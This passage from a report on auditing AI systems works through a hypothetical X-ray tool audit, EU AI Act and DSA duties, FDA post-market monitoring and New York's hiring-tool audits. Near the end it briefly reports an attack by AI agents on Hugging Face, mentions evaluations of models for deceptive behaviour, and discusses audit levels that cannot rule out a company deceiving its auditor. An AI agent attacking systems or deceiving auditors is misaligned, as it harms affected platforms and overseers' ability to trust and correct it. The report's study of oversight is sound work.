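Saying that the tool failed the limit would be wrong, because 85% lies within the interval. A tool that only just met the limit would catch 213 or fewer in about one quarter out of ten. Saying that the auditor found no significant breach would be equally wrong, because many readers would take that as a pass. The result does count against the 90% claim, because the interval stops at 86%.

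Waiting another quarter might not settle the question. If the tool again caught 213 of 260, the interval for both quarters combined would run from 78% to almost exactly 85%. A test on 600 stored positives would be faster and slightly more precise, as long as the hospital sets that number beforehand.

The hospital also needs a rule for whether a tool can be used while there is no proof that it meets or breaches the limit. It might require proof that a new tool meets the limit before anyone uses it, but keep an existing tool running until there is proof of a breach. The auditor should include both the rule and the limit in the report.

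**Finding C: staff use the tool on children**

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The intended use covers patients aged 18 or over |
| Evidence | The tool processed a further 780 images, all from children. It flagged 15 of 16 collapsed lungs, or 94% (interval 72% to 99%) |
| Likely cause | The children's ward left the age field blank, and the tool accepts images without an age |
| People affected | The children in the 780 images, including one whose collapsed lung the tool missed |
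| Severity | High, because staff may trust a tool that nobody has validated for children |
| Decision | Use outside the intended use. The hospital blocks images from the children's ward and sends other images without an age straight to a doctor. The ward reviews the missed case |
| Owner | Hospital's IT manager for the block; head of the children's ward for the review; provider for the age check |
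| Deadline | Block and review by 14 October 2026; new age check by 30 November |

The ward should stop despite the 94% result because the true figure could be as low as 72%, which would mean missing more than one child in four. Even after a full year of equally good results (60 of 64), the lower end of the interval would only just reach the 85% limit. That limit was written for adults, and the hospital might want a stricter one for children.

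If the provider wants to extend the tool to children, a test on stored images and then a silent trial on the ward would produce better evidence than unapproved use.

### The overall opinion

For each obligation, a DSA auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means that the company complied, but the auditor either recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion or comments on the benchmarks the company used.

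Accountants use different categories. A "qualified" conclusion means that the subject is sound except for a specific and significant problem. An "adverse" conclusion means that the problem is too widespread to treat as an exception. An auditor who lacks the evidence to decide can issue a disclaimer, which withholds a conclusion, or withdraw from the work.

The difference would matter for the X-ray tool. If only a tenth of the positives had come from portable machines, and the tool's sensitivity on each type of machine were unchanged, it would have caught about 87% of positives overall. An accountant could then have written that the tool met its limits except on portable machines. "Positive with comments" would be misleading, because the tool would still have breached its limits in one subgroup. With the actual results, the conclusion on sensitivity has to be adverse.

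The DSA has no such middle category for the overall opinion either, since one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, even though only 6% of conclusions on individual obligations were negative. This is roughly what we would expect, since a service with 50 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, would have a 95% chance of a negative overall opinion.

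An opinion that almost every company fails does little to help readers tell a minor lapse from a serious one. KPMG, which audits some of these services, also found that auditors interpreted the categories differently. X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation but gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

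A short statement that reports each main result separately would be more useful. For the specimen audit, it could read: "Version 1.0 did not meet the hospital's sensitivity limit for adults between July and September 2026. It met the specificity limit and shortened waits. Staff also used it on children, for whom nobody has validated it."

### When auditors withhold a conclusion

In the first round of DSA audits, auditors gave no conclusion on whether four services had met some of their most important duties, which concern risks to society such as the spread of illegal content. The auditors reasoned that the Commission, which was investigating those services, might hold evidence they had not seen. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for withholding conclusions for this reason, and argues that an audit matters most where a regulator already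 suspects a breach.

X's auditor, FTI Consulting, took the opposite approach and reached negative conclusions on some of the duties under investigation. Albert reports that X declined to follow the recommendations and then hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on those duties. The change shows how easily a company can replace a critical report with one that reaches no conclusion, though it doesn't prove that X was looking for a more lenient auditor.

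Solarova and colleagues found a related problem when they compared how four first-round reports covered three provisions. TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not verify some effects of users' settings on recommendations, and they reached negative conclusions. Other platforms' auditors faced similar difficulties but wrote about them less openly and reached positive conclusions. Four reports are too few to establish a general pattern, but auditors have a reason to be vague if they expect candour to count against their client.

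An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion should therefore still publish the evidence. Finding B includes the 213 catches, the 47 misses and the interval, so readers can see that the result leans towards a breach, which they could not tell from "no conclusion" alone.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states an opinion directly, such as "the tool met its sensitivity limit". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and usually states the conclusion as a double negative, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the tool missed its limit".

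How much reassurance the second sentence offers depends on how thoroughly the auditor checked. An auditor who interviewed staff and re-read 100 random X-rays would see about two collapsed lungs. Even a tool that missed half of all cases would catch both a quarter of the time. Anyone who offers limited assurance should therefore state, next to the conclusion, what work they did.

One report can combine the two levels. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes an example for company sustainability reports. The hospital's auditor could give reasonable assurance on sensitivity, after two radiologists had read every image, and limited assurance on whether the log of rejected images was complete. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for leading AI companies, based largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

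A 95% confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients arrived that quarter. If the log omitted the images that crashed the tool, or the radiologists had seen the flags, the interval could be narrow and still be wrong. The assurance level differs from the confidence interval because it should also reflect those risks.

The DSA requires reasonable assurance, but EY wrote in its YouTube report that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Other auditors included similar statements. Holznagel calls this a white flag, because much of the risk lies in those systems. A section on limits should be specific enough to show readers what the audit did not cover. "We did not test images taken while the main server was offline" is specific enough, but a general warning that algorithms can be unreliable could apply to any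 audit.

### The provider's reply and the corrective actions

Brundage and colleagues recommend showing the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. They also want the auditor to record the company's objections and explain how the auditor dealt with them. The provider might object to Finding A on the grounds that the portable machines were a model it had never tested. If the intended use excluded that model, the 100 portable images would belong in a finding about out-of-scope use, and the tool's sensitivity in its intended use would be 91%. But the claims table lists portable machines without naming models, so the shortfall stands.

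An auditor and a company can agree on the facts and still disagree about the conclusion. Pornhub refuses to verify the age of all its users because, it says, doing so would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI Consulting rejected that argument and in 2026 rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Readers who can see both arguments can judge which is stronger, and they can also see that the negative conclusion did not change the company's policy.

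*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces a DSA provision that requires auditors to recommend specific measures and a timeframe when their opinion is not positive. The company then publishes an implementation report, which makes inaction visible, as it did with X. Hospitals could do the same by publishing a short update when each deadline passes, with evidence that the action worked. Evidence that version 1.1 caught 330 of 360 collapsed lungs on portable machines might be enough to close Finding A, but the release of version 1.1 alone would not.

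Galdon Clavell notes that algorithmic auditors, unlike financial ones, often propose solutions and monitor how companies carry them out. This is useful, but an auditor who designed the repair for the portable machines would later have to judge their own work. Someone else should test the repair, or the auditor should at least disclose the conflict of interest.

### When the conclusions expire

An audit of an AI system can go out of date within days. While Solarova and colleagues were preparing their study, some features that TikTok had used to explain its recommendations disappeared from the app. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to remain valid only while their assumptions hold. The auditor would list those assumptions, such as the model version and the safeguards, and specify which changes require a new review. After such a change, the conclusion would automatically stop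 being valid, even if nobody had found a problem.

For a positive conclusion about the X-ray tool, the conditions might be:

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model or the alert threshold | The conclusions on accuracy lapse at once |
| Doctors stop reading every image | The whole opinion lapses, because each miss could do more harm |
| Portable machines supply more than 5% of images | The conclusion on sensitivity lapses until someone checks the results by machine |
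| The cumulative-sum chart raises an alarm | The hospital marks the conclusion "under review" |
| Monitoring stops for more than two weeks | The hospital marks the conclusion "under review" |
| Twelve months pass | Everything lapses |

The condition on portable machines is useful because the hospital can check it without knowing the correct answer for any image. If those machines supplied 3% of images at the previous audit, its conclusion would have stopped applying when their share rose to almost 12%, before readers had confirmed any additional misses.

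It is difficult to decide which changes should cause an audit's conclusions to expire. If every small software update did, the hospital would either pay for constant audits or learn to ignore the warnings, but if only major releases did, a changed threshold could go unreviewed. Brundage and colleagues point out that information security and aviation already have versions of this arrangement, but that AI changes more often and nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. They suggest that companies tell auditors about changes in advance. The auditor could then rerun a fixed set of cases on the new version and extend the conclusions if the results hold.

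Negative conclusions need expiry conditions too. Once the provider repairs the tool and an auditor confirms the repair, Finding A should remain in the record, clearly marked as describing version 1.0.

### What to publish and what to keep for the regulator

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, senior executives and sometimes regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that any summary the company publishes is fair. Galdon Clavell wants more made public, including the method, the improvements made and a plan for follow-up audits. The company would keep the details in an internal report.

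The fuller version seems better for a tool that affects patients. A hospital considering the X-ray tool would need to know that it failed on portable machines, and a summary could easily leave that out. The public version should include the version tested, the intended use, the criteria, the results with intervals and by subgroup, the findings, the provider's reply and the expiry conditions, none of which would help a competitor copy the model.

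Only the regulator or people bound by confidentiality should receive other material, such as patients' images and records, the model's code, and instructions for getting around safeguards. For language models, this also includes private test questions, since a provider could train the next version on them. A security flaw can stay out of the public version of the report until the provider fixes it, as long as the regulator and affected deployers know about it.

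Small numbers can also identify patients. Finding C mentions one child with a missed collapsed lung at one named hospital in one quarter, and people in the town might work out who the child was. The public version could combine the figures with those from other hospitals, or report the number of images and omit the single case.

An audit report should show where material has been removed and why. A note such as "two pages on a security flaw, available to the regulator" is enough. Holznagel says that sensitive information may justify removing passages from a published DSA report, but not leaving the audit work undone. If the company and the auditor disagree about what to remove, Brundage and colleagues would send the dispute to arbitration.

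A common format would also make reports easier to compare. Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of DSA reports so that people can follow one topic across companies and years. Scott and Jahangir warn that the search matches exact words, so it can miss passages that use different terms. The ICO, by contrast, tailors the scope of each audit and states that readers should not compare its reports. Auditors could still tailor the scope while presenting the version, criteria, counts and intervals in the same table every time, which would let a hospital compare two collapsed-lung tools before buying one.

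## What does the law require, and what has it produced?

The EU has detailed rules for monitoring AI systems after release, but most of them do not apply yet. In the US, the FDA is still deciding how to track AI devices once hospitals are using them. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and researchers and a state auditor have since checked what employers do.

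### The EU's chain of duties

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. Many medical devices do, and the collapsed-lung tool would probably be one of them. Other systems, such as a tool that ranks CVs, are high-risk because the Act lists their use, in this case selecting job applicants.

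| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean for the collapsed-lung tool |
|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | The tool records events automatically, and each party keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Declared accuracy (Articles 13 and 15) | Provider | The instructions give the tool's accuracy and the measures behind it |
| Monitoring plan (Article 72) | Provider | The provider collects and analyses data on the tool's performance throughout its life |
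| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | The hospital follows the instructions, watches how the tool works and suspends it if it may be dangerous |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Provider | The provider immediately repairs, withdraws, disables or recalls a tool that breaks the rules, and tells the hospitals |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities |

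Each duty depends on the others, but the law connects some of them only weakly. The provider of the collapsed-lung tool can count the images the tool flags, but only the hospital knows which patients had a collapsed lung. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and it does not require a hospital to check unflagged images. The provider should therefore write that check into the sales contract.

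Six months is also a short time to keep logs. An employer that wants to know whether its CV tool picks good workers might compare the tool's scores with performance reviews a year later. By then it could lawfully have deleted the scores, unless another law required it to keep them.

The Act sets no acceptance limit, so it is also unclear how far performance can fall before the provider has to act. If the provider sets its own limit in the monitoring plan, both it and any auditor can use that limit to decide whether performance has fallen too far.

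### Deadlines for serious incidents

The current text of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's version, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four harms. These are death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A CV-screening tool that illegally rejects pregnant applicants could qualify under the fundamental rights category even if nobody is physically hurt.

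| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider learns of the incident, but the provider has to report sooner if it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer that discovers a serious incident has to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

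For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because deaths and injuries go through the EU's existing reporting system for devices. The provider of the collapsed-lung tool would therefore need to know both sets of rules.

Incident reports are poorly suited to detecting a gradual decline. Perhaps none of the 60 patients whom the tool missed in the specimen audit suffered harm that a doctor could trace to the longer wait. The provider would then have no serious incident to report, even though the tool had clearly breached its limit, and only routine measurement would reveal the problem.

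### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last situation is likely to be common with general-purpose chatbots. Suppose an employer instructs a chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's maker did not supply it as a hiring tool, but ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer must then declare the system's accuracy, write a monitoring plan and report serious incidents, although it did not build the model and may know little about it.

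The original provider must supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If its usage policy says this, the employer can be left to meet all of the duties without that help. An employer should read the policy before using the system in a high-risk way, because it may be unable to comply without the provider.

A deployer that uses a system outside its instructions does not always become a provider. The specimen audit found that a children's ward was sending X-rays to a tool for adults. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system itself, and the ward had only left the age field blank, so the hospital would probably still be a deployer, though one that had ignored the instructions. If its IT department had removed the age check and officially introduced the tool on the ward, the case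 for treating the hospital as the provider would be much stronger.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its main effect on monitoring is to delay it.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to decide which duties it can limit for products that other EU laws already cover |
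| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements start for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start for products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The requirements were delayed by 16 months for listed uses, from August 2026, and by 12 months for products, from August 2027. The technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both behind schedule. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before anyone could tell them in detail how.

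The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The amendment replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers can fit their plans to their organisations. There is a good argument for this, since a CV tool and an X-ray tool need very different measurements. But a binding template could have required every provider to state an acceptance limit and a sample size, and to name a person responsible for responding to alarms. Without a binding template, a provider could write a plan that commits it to very little. The requirements for providers of hiring tools also start only three months after the deadline for the guidance.

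A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities.

This could discourage repairs. Suppose version 1.0 of the collapsed-lung tool is on sale before August 2028 and performs badly on portable X-ray machines. If retraining the model counts as a significant change, version 1.1 would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while the faulty version would not. Device law would still require its provider to deal with a dangerous fault, but a provider of a CV tool might well leave a mediocre product alone. The Commission could reduce the problem by clarifying that a repair which restores the original performance is not a significant change.

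### New powers for the AI Office

The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for those that are, or are built into, very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds. National authorities still supervise medical devices, including the collapsed-lung tool.

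The office can order a company to provide access to its system, explain how the system works, and keep any data needed for an investigation. It can also inspect premises and appoint outside experts and auditors. A company that refuses to cooperate could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. The European Union also requires the office to publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the company's name and any fine.

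For systems that are part of a very large platform, the office is supposed to start with the audits that the company already commissions under the Digital Services Act. Those auditors have often withheld conclusions, so the office's power to appoint its own auditors could be important. The law does not require the office to use that power, though, and the office will need enough technical staff to know when it should.

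A separate rule requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", whether or not anyone has built a high-risk system on the model. This duty has applied since August 2025 and does not depend on the new dates for the high-risk rules.

### What Article 72 means for now

The amendment delayed the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Article 72 is in a different part, so it formally started to apply on 2 August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and it requires them to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. A regulator would therefore have little to enforce before December 2027, although a court could read the text differently.

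The provider of a medical device cannot wait, because EU device law already requires it to collect and review experience with the device once it is on the market. The AI Act will let the provider combine the monitoring plans required by the two laws. For the collapsed-lung tool, the existing plan, which until now has mostly dealt with complaints, could be expanded to include the sensitivity limit, the checks on unflagged images and the results by type of machine.

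A company that sells hiring tools may have no equivalent duty yet. It could still use 2027 to try its monitoring plan on a few customers' data and find out whether those customers can supply the outcomes it needs. Buyers can already ask for a monitoring plan in their contracts. An auditor who examines such a system before December 2027 should describe a missing plan as a weakness, or as a breach of contract if the contract required one, but not as a breach of the high-risk rules.

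### The US device regulator's search for a method

US law requires device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. This rule works better for a broken pump than for an AI tool that has become less accurate. When the collapsed-lung tool misses a case, the radiologist sees an ordinary unflagged image, and nobody has an obvious malfunction to report.

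Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains that the FDA first considered a special approval route for algorithms that keep learning. The agency later moved towards a "total product life cycle" approach, which covers a device from design through use. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that follows this approach and recommends that companies plan how to monitor performance after release. Companies would not be required to follow the guidance even once it is final. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), Nick Paul Taylor reports that the draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the coming year.

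On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It explained that many devices had been evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves as patients and clinical practice change. It asked which methods hospitals already used at scale, how staff behaviour affects a device over time, and what had stopped people from monitoring. The agency stressed that it was not proposing new policy.

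Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The American Medical Informatics Association supported continuous monitoring and wanted institutions to pool their data, according to AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025). Pooling would help most with small subgroups.

The FDA's next major step was another request for comment, a discussion paper published in August 2026 on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA (2026)). The paper, which covers monitoring among other topics, received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that idea but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

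In December 2026, the FDA hired ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in practice (ECRI (2026)). ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil (2026)). ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after that, the full results will not appear before spring 2028.

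The project could provide comparable data on the same device from many hospitals, which US regulators have lacked. However, hospitals that volunteer probably monitor their tools more carefully than most, so the dashboards may show better results than patients typically get. ECRI is still looking for hospitals to help develop its evaluation framework, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). In the meantime, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, advises buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

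### What recalls and hospital surveys show

Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues published a study of AI device recalls in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. Of 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 (about 6%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors.

About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. This suggests that many faults were present from the start and testing before release missed them. Recalls were also more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. But the study may overstate how early recalls tend to happen, because it ended before devices authorised in 2024 could have had late recalls.

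The 6% figure doesn't measure how many AI devices work badly. A recall happens only after someone finds a fault, so a device that nobody monitors can work badly and never be recalled. Some recalls also concern hardware or ordinary software rather than the AI. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may have been worse, or the companies may have had more users to notice faults and more staff to deal with them.

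Many hospitals do not look for these faults themselves. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and published the results in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their patient record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias.

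About a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using predictive models without having checked their accuracy locally. Monitoring is probably worse than these figures suggest, because hospitals described their own practices and a single check at installation could count as an evaluation. The University of Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model shows what a local check can find.

Hospitals with more money and those that built their own models were more likely to do local checks. Simply requiring every hospital to evaluate its models might therefore be hardest on the hospitals that most need help. Shared services, such as the American College of Radiology's registry or ECRI's project, could give small hospitals some of the benefit at lower cost.

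### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

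The audit has to compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so their selection rates are 50% and 40%. The "impact ratio" for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a long-standing rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem.

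Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might face a lawsuit under discrimination law. The law has never required companies to prove their software is free from bias, although early news reports said it did.

The audit also does not cover whether the tool picks good workers. A tool that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1, given enough applicants, and would pass the rule of thumb. An employer that wants to know whether the tool works for its intended use needs a separate test against job performance.

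For tools that produce a score, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median. These shares can differ from the shares the employer selects. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine are men, men are nine times as likely as women to get an interview.

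Missing data can matter just as much. Suppose that, in the example with 50 men and 40 women advancing, another 50 applicants did not state their sex and ten of them advanced. The published ratio would still be 0.8. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.67. If all were men, 40% of each group would have advanced and the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported results consistent with the 0.8 rule, but that missing data could often have hidden a violation.

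### How many employers published an audit?

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audits. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly. For example, a score counts if it has more weight than any other criterion, so an employer that says its managers give equal weight to a score and an interview may not need an audit. Outsiders cannot check such a claim. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because a missing audit does not show whether an employer complied.

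Most of the published results were favorable. The 13 distinct reports that the students found contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. But the published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because an employer with poor results has a good reason to decide that its tool is not covered, or to stop using it before publishing anything.

Gerchick's team searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although more than 98% use software to manage applications, according to an industry report. The city had no central collection, so the researchers searched company websites one at a time. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the evidence of any change. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

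Applicants would have even more trouble. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study with the students, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, an association for human resources staff, that the law was "absolutely toothless".

### The state comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The review found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 problems, according to Langley.

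That gap shows that a proper check could find many problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department had also handled complaints inconsistently and done little checking on its own initiative. Relying on complaints makes little sense here because applicants who never receive a notice are unlikely to know that a tool was involved.

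The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. These amounts are small, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe more than half a million dollars. In practice, the law has been weaker than these penalties suggest.

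The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their firm performs these audits and would benefit from it.

### Should such laws be kept?

Critics can make a strong case that New York's law has mainly produced paperwork. Few employers publish audits, applicants rarely see them, and an employer can comply even if its audit has terrible results. There is no evidence that the law has made hiring fairer. The law may even have done some harm if employers use a narrow audit to suggest that their tools are free from bias. The EU could repeat the mistake with monitoring plans that providers write once and file with their technical documents.

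The case for repairing the law is that most of these failures have specific causes that lawmakers can change. Gerchick and colleagues support a central collection of audits, a standard format and a duty to preserve old versions. These changes would cost little compared with the audits themselves. They would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours and would let applicants look up an employer in minutes.

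Fixing the scope is probably more important. The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses software to score or filter applicants and to explain any exemption it claims. The department could then investigate false declarations. Without this change, stricter enforcement might mainly punish employers that admit their tools are covered, and give the others another reason not to admit it.

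The audits also need clearer rules. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law leaves auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city could require results at the cut-off the employer uses, with a range showing how much missing data could change them. A minimum impact ratio is harder to justify, because a low ratio can have a lawful explanation or occur by chance in a small sample. A reasonable compromise would be to require the employer to investigate and publish an explanation whenever the ratio falls below 0.8.

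Repealing the law would remove most of the public evidence about these tools. The 116 audits are flawed, but outsiders had almost nothing to examine before 2023. The comptroller could also test the department's work only because the law gave employers specific duties. A law that targets discrimination directly might be a better alternative to repeal. Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An Illinois employer can therefore be liable for a biased tool even if no one has audited it, but an applicant would still need the kind of data that New York's audits are supposed to provide to prove bias.

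The EU has time to learn from this before its hiring rules start in December 2027. The monitoring plans it requires will go into technical files that authorities can demand but the public generally cannot see. If the Commission's template included a short public summary, with the acceptance limit, the latest results and the number of cases they are based on, employers could compare hiring tools before buying one. Because the template is voluntary, employers would probably have to insist on the summary.

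## How much access and independence does an auditor need?

In the specimen audit of the collapsed-lung tool, the auditor had the hospital's logs and a reliable reading of every adult image. With only the tool and some test images, the auditor might have confirmed the provider's claims without learning that a children's ward was using the tool. But deeper access costs more and exposes more secrets, so the auditor should ask only for the access needed to check the claim.

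### What each kind of access can test

An auditor who can query a system submits inputs and examines the outputs. The auditor chooses the inputs, so the provider cannot pick only ones the system handles well. But the results depend on how closely those inputs resemble real use, and the auditor has to trust that customers get the same version that was tested.

Logs and documents cover real use, but the auditor has to trust whoever kept them. In the specimen audit, the tool caught 200 of 260 collapsed lungs, or 77%. If someone had deleted 25 of the 60 misses from the log, the tool would have appeared to catch 200 of 235, or 85.1%, just above the limit. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the deletion. If the hospital keeps a separate list of patients diagnosed with a collapsed lung, the auditor could pick 30 of them at random and look for them in the log, with about a 96% chance of finding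 at least one missing.

Model internals include the numbers a model learned, its internal activity as it produces an answer, and the versions its developer saved during training. With these and the training data, an auditor can check whether the developer trained the model on the test cases. Interviews and governance records, such as meeting minutes, help establish what managers knew. They might show that the hospital's cumulative-sum chart raised an alarm in July and that nobody acted on it.

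| Access | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | The chatbot refuses the auditor's requests for treatment advice | Few real users ask for treatment advice |
| Logs and documents | The tool caught at least 85% of collapsed lungs last quarter, if the log is complete | The log is complete |
| Model internals and training data | The developer did not train the model on the test images | Doctors read every unflagged image |
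| Staff and governance records | Managers saw the test results before they approved the launch | The tool's sensitivity is 90% |

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a general-purpose model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model by its own staff. Apollo evaluates models for deceptive behaviour and wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Even so, testing a finished model cannot show whether an AI company's monitoring has gaps.

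### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues rank audits of leading AI companies by how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | What the auditor assumes about the company | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information it supplies is honest; the conclusions mainly concern particular systems | A starting point for all of the most capable AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of what it states is reliable without checking; the auditor sees more non-public information and examines risks across the company | What the most advanced developers should aim for soon |
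| AAL-3 | Still less, though the auditor cannot rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing important depends on its honesty, because the auditor can rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |

The best current audits reach only AAL-1, so even they could miss a determined attempt to mislead the auditor. The hospital's deleted records of missed cases are fairly easy to find because the hospital has other records of the same patients. But an AI company's training runs and internal use of its models may leave records only on computers the company controls. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for research on how to verify such records, and leading companies to take part in early trials.

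The levels do not measure how good the company or its system is. An AAL-2 audit can find serious problems, and a favourable AAL-1 audit can still be correct. Lower levels may also be enough for many questions about performance, because a system can perform poorly without its developer deceiving anyone. Epic's first sepsis model disappointed hospitals in this way.

Contributors to the proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI companies. They know the work well, but their organisations would benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

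### Who should carry out the audit?

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | Can examine almost anything, all year round | Its staff work for the company |
| Outside firm paid by the company | Combines outside expertise with access by contract | The company can replace it |
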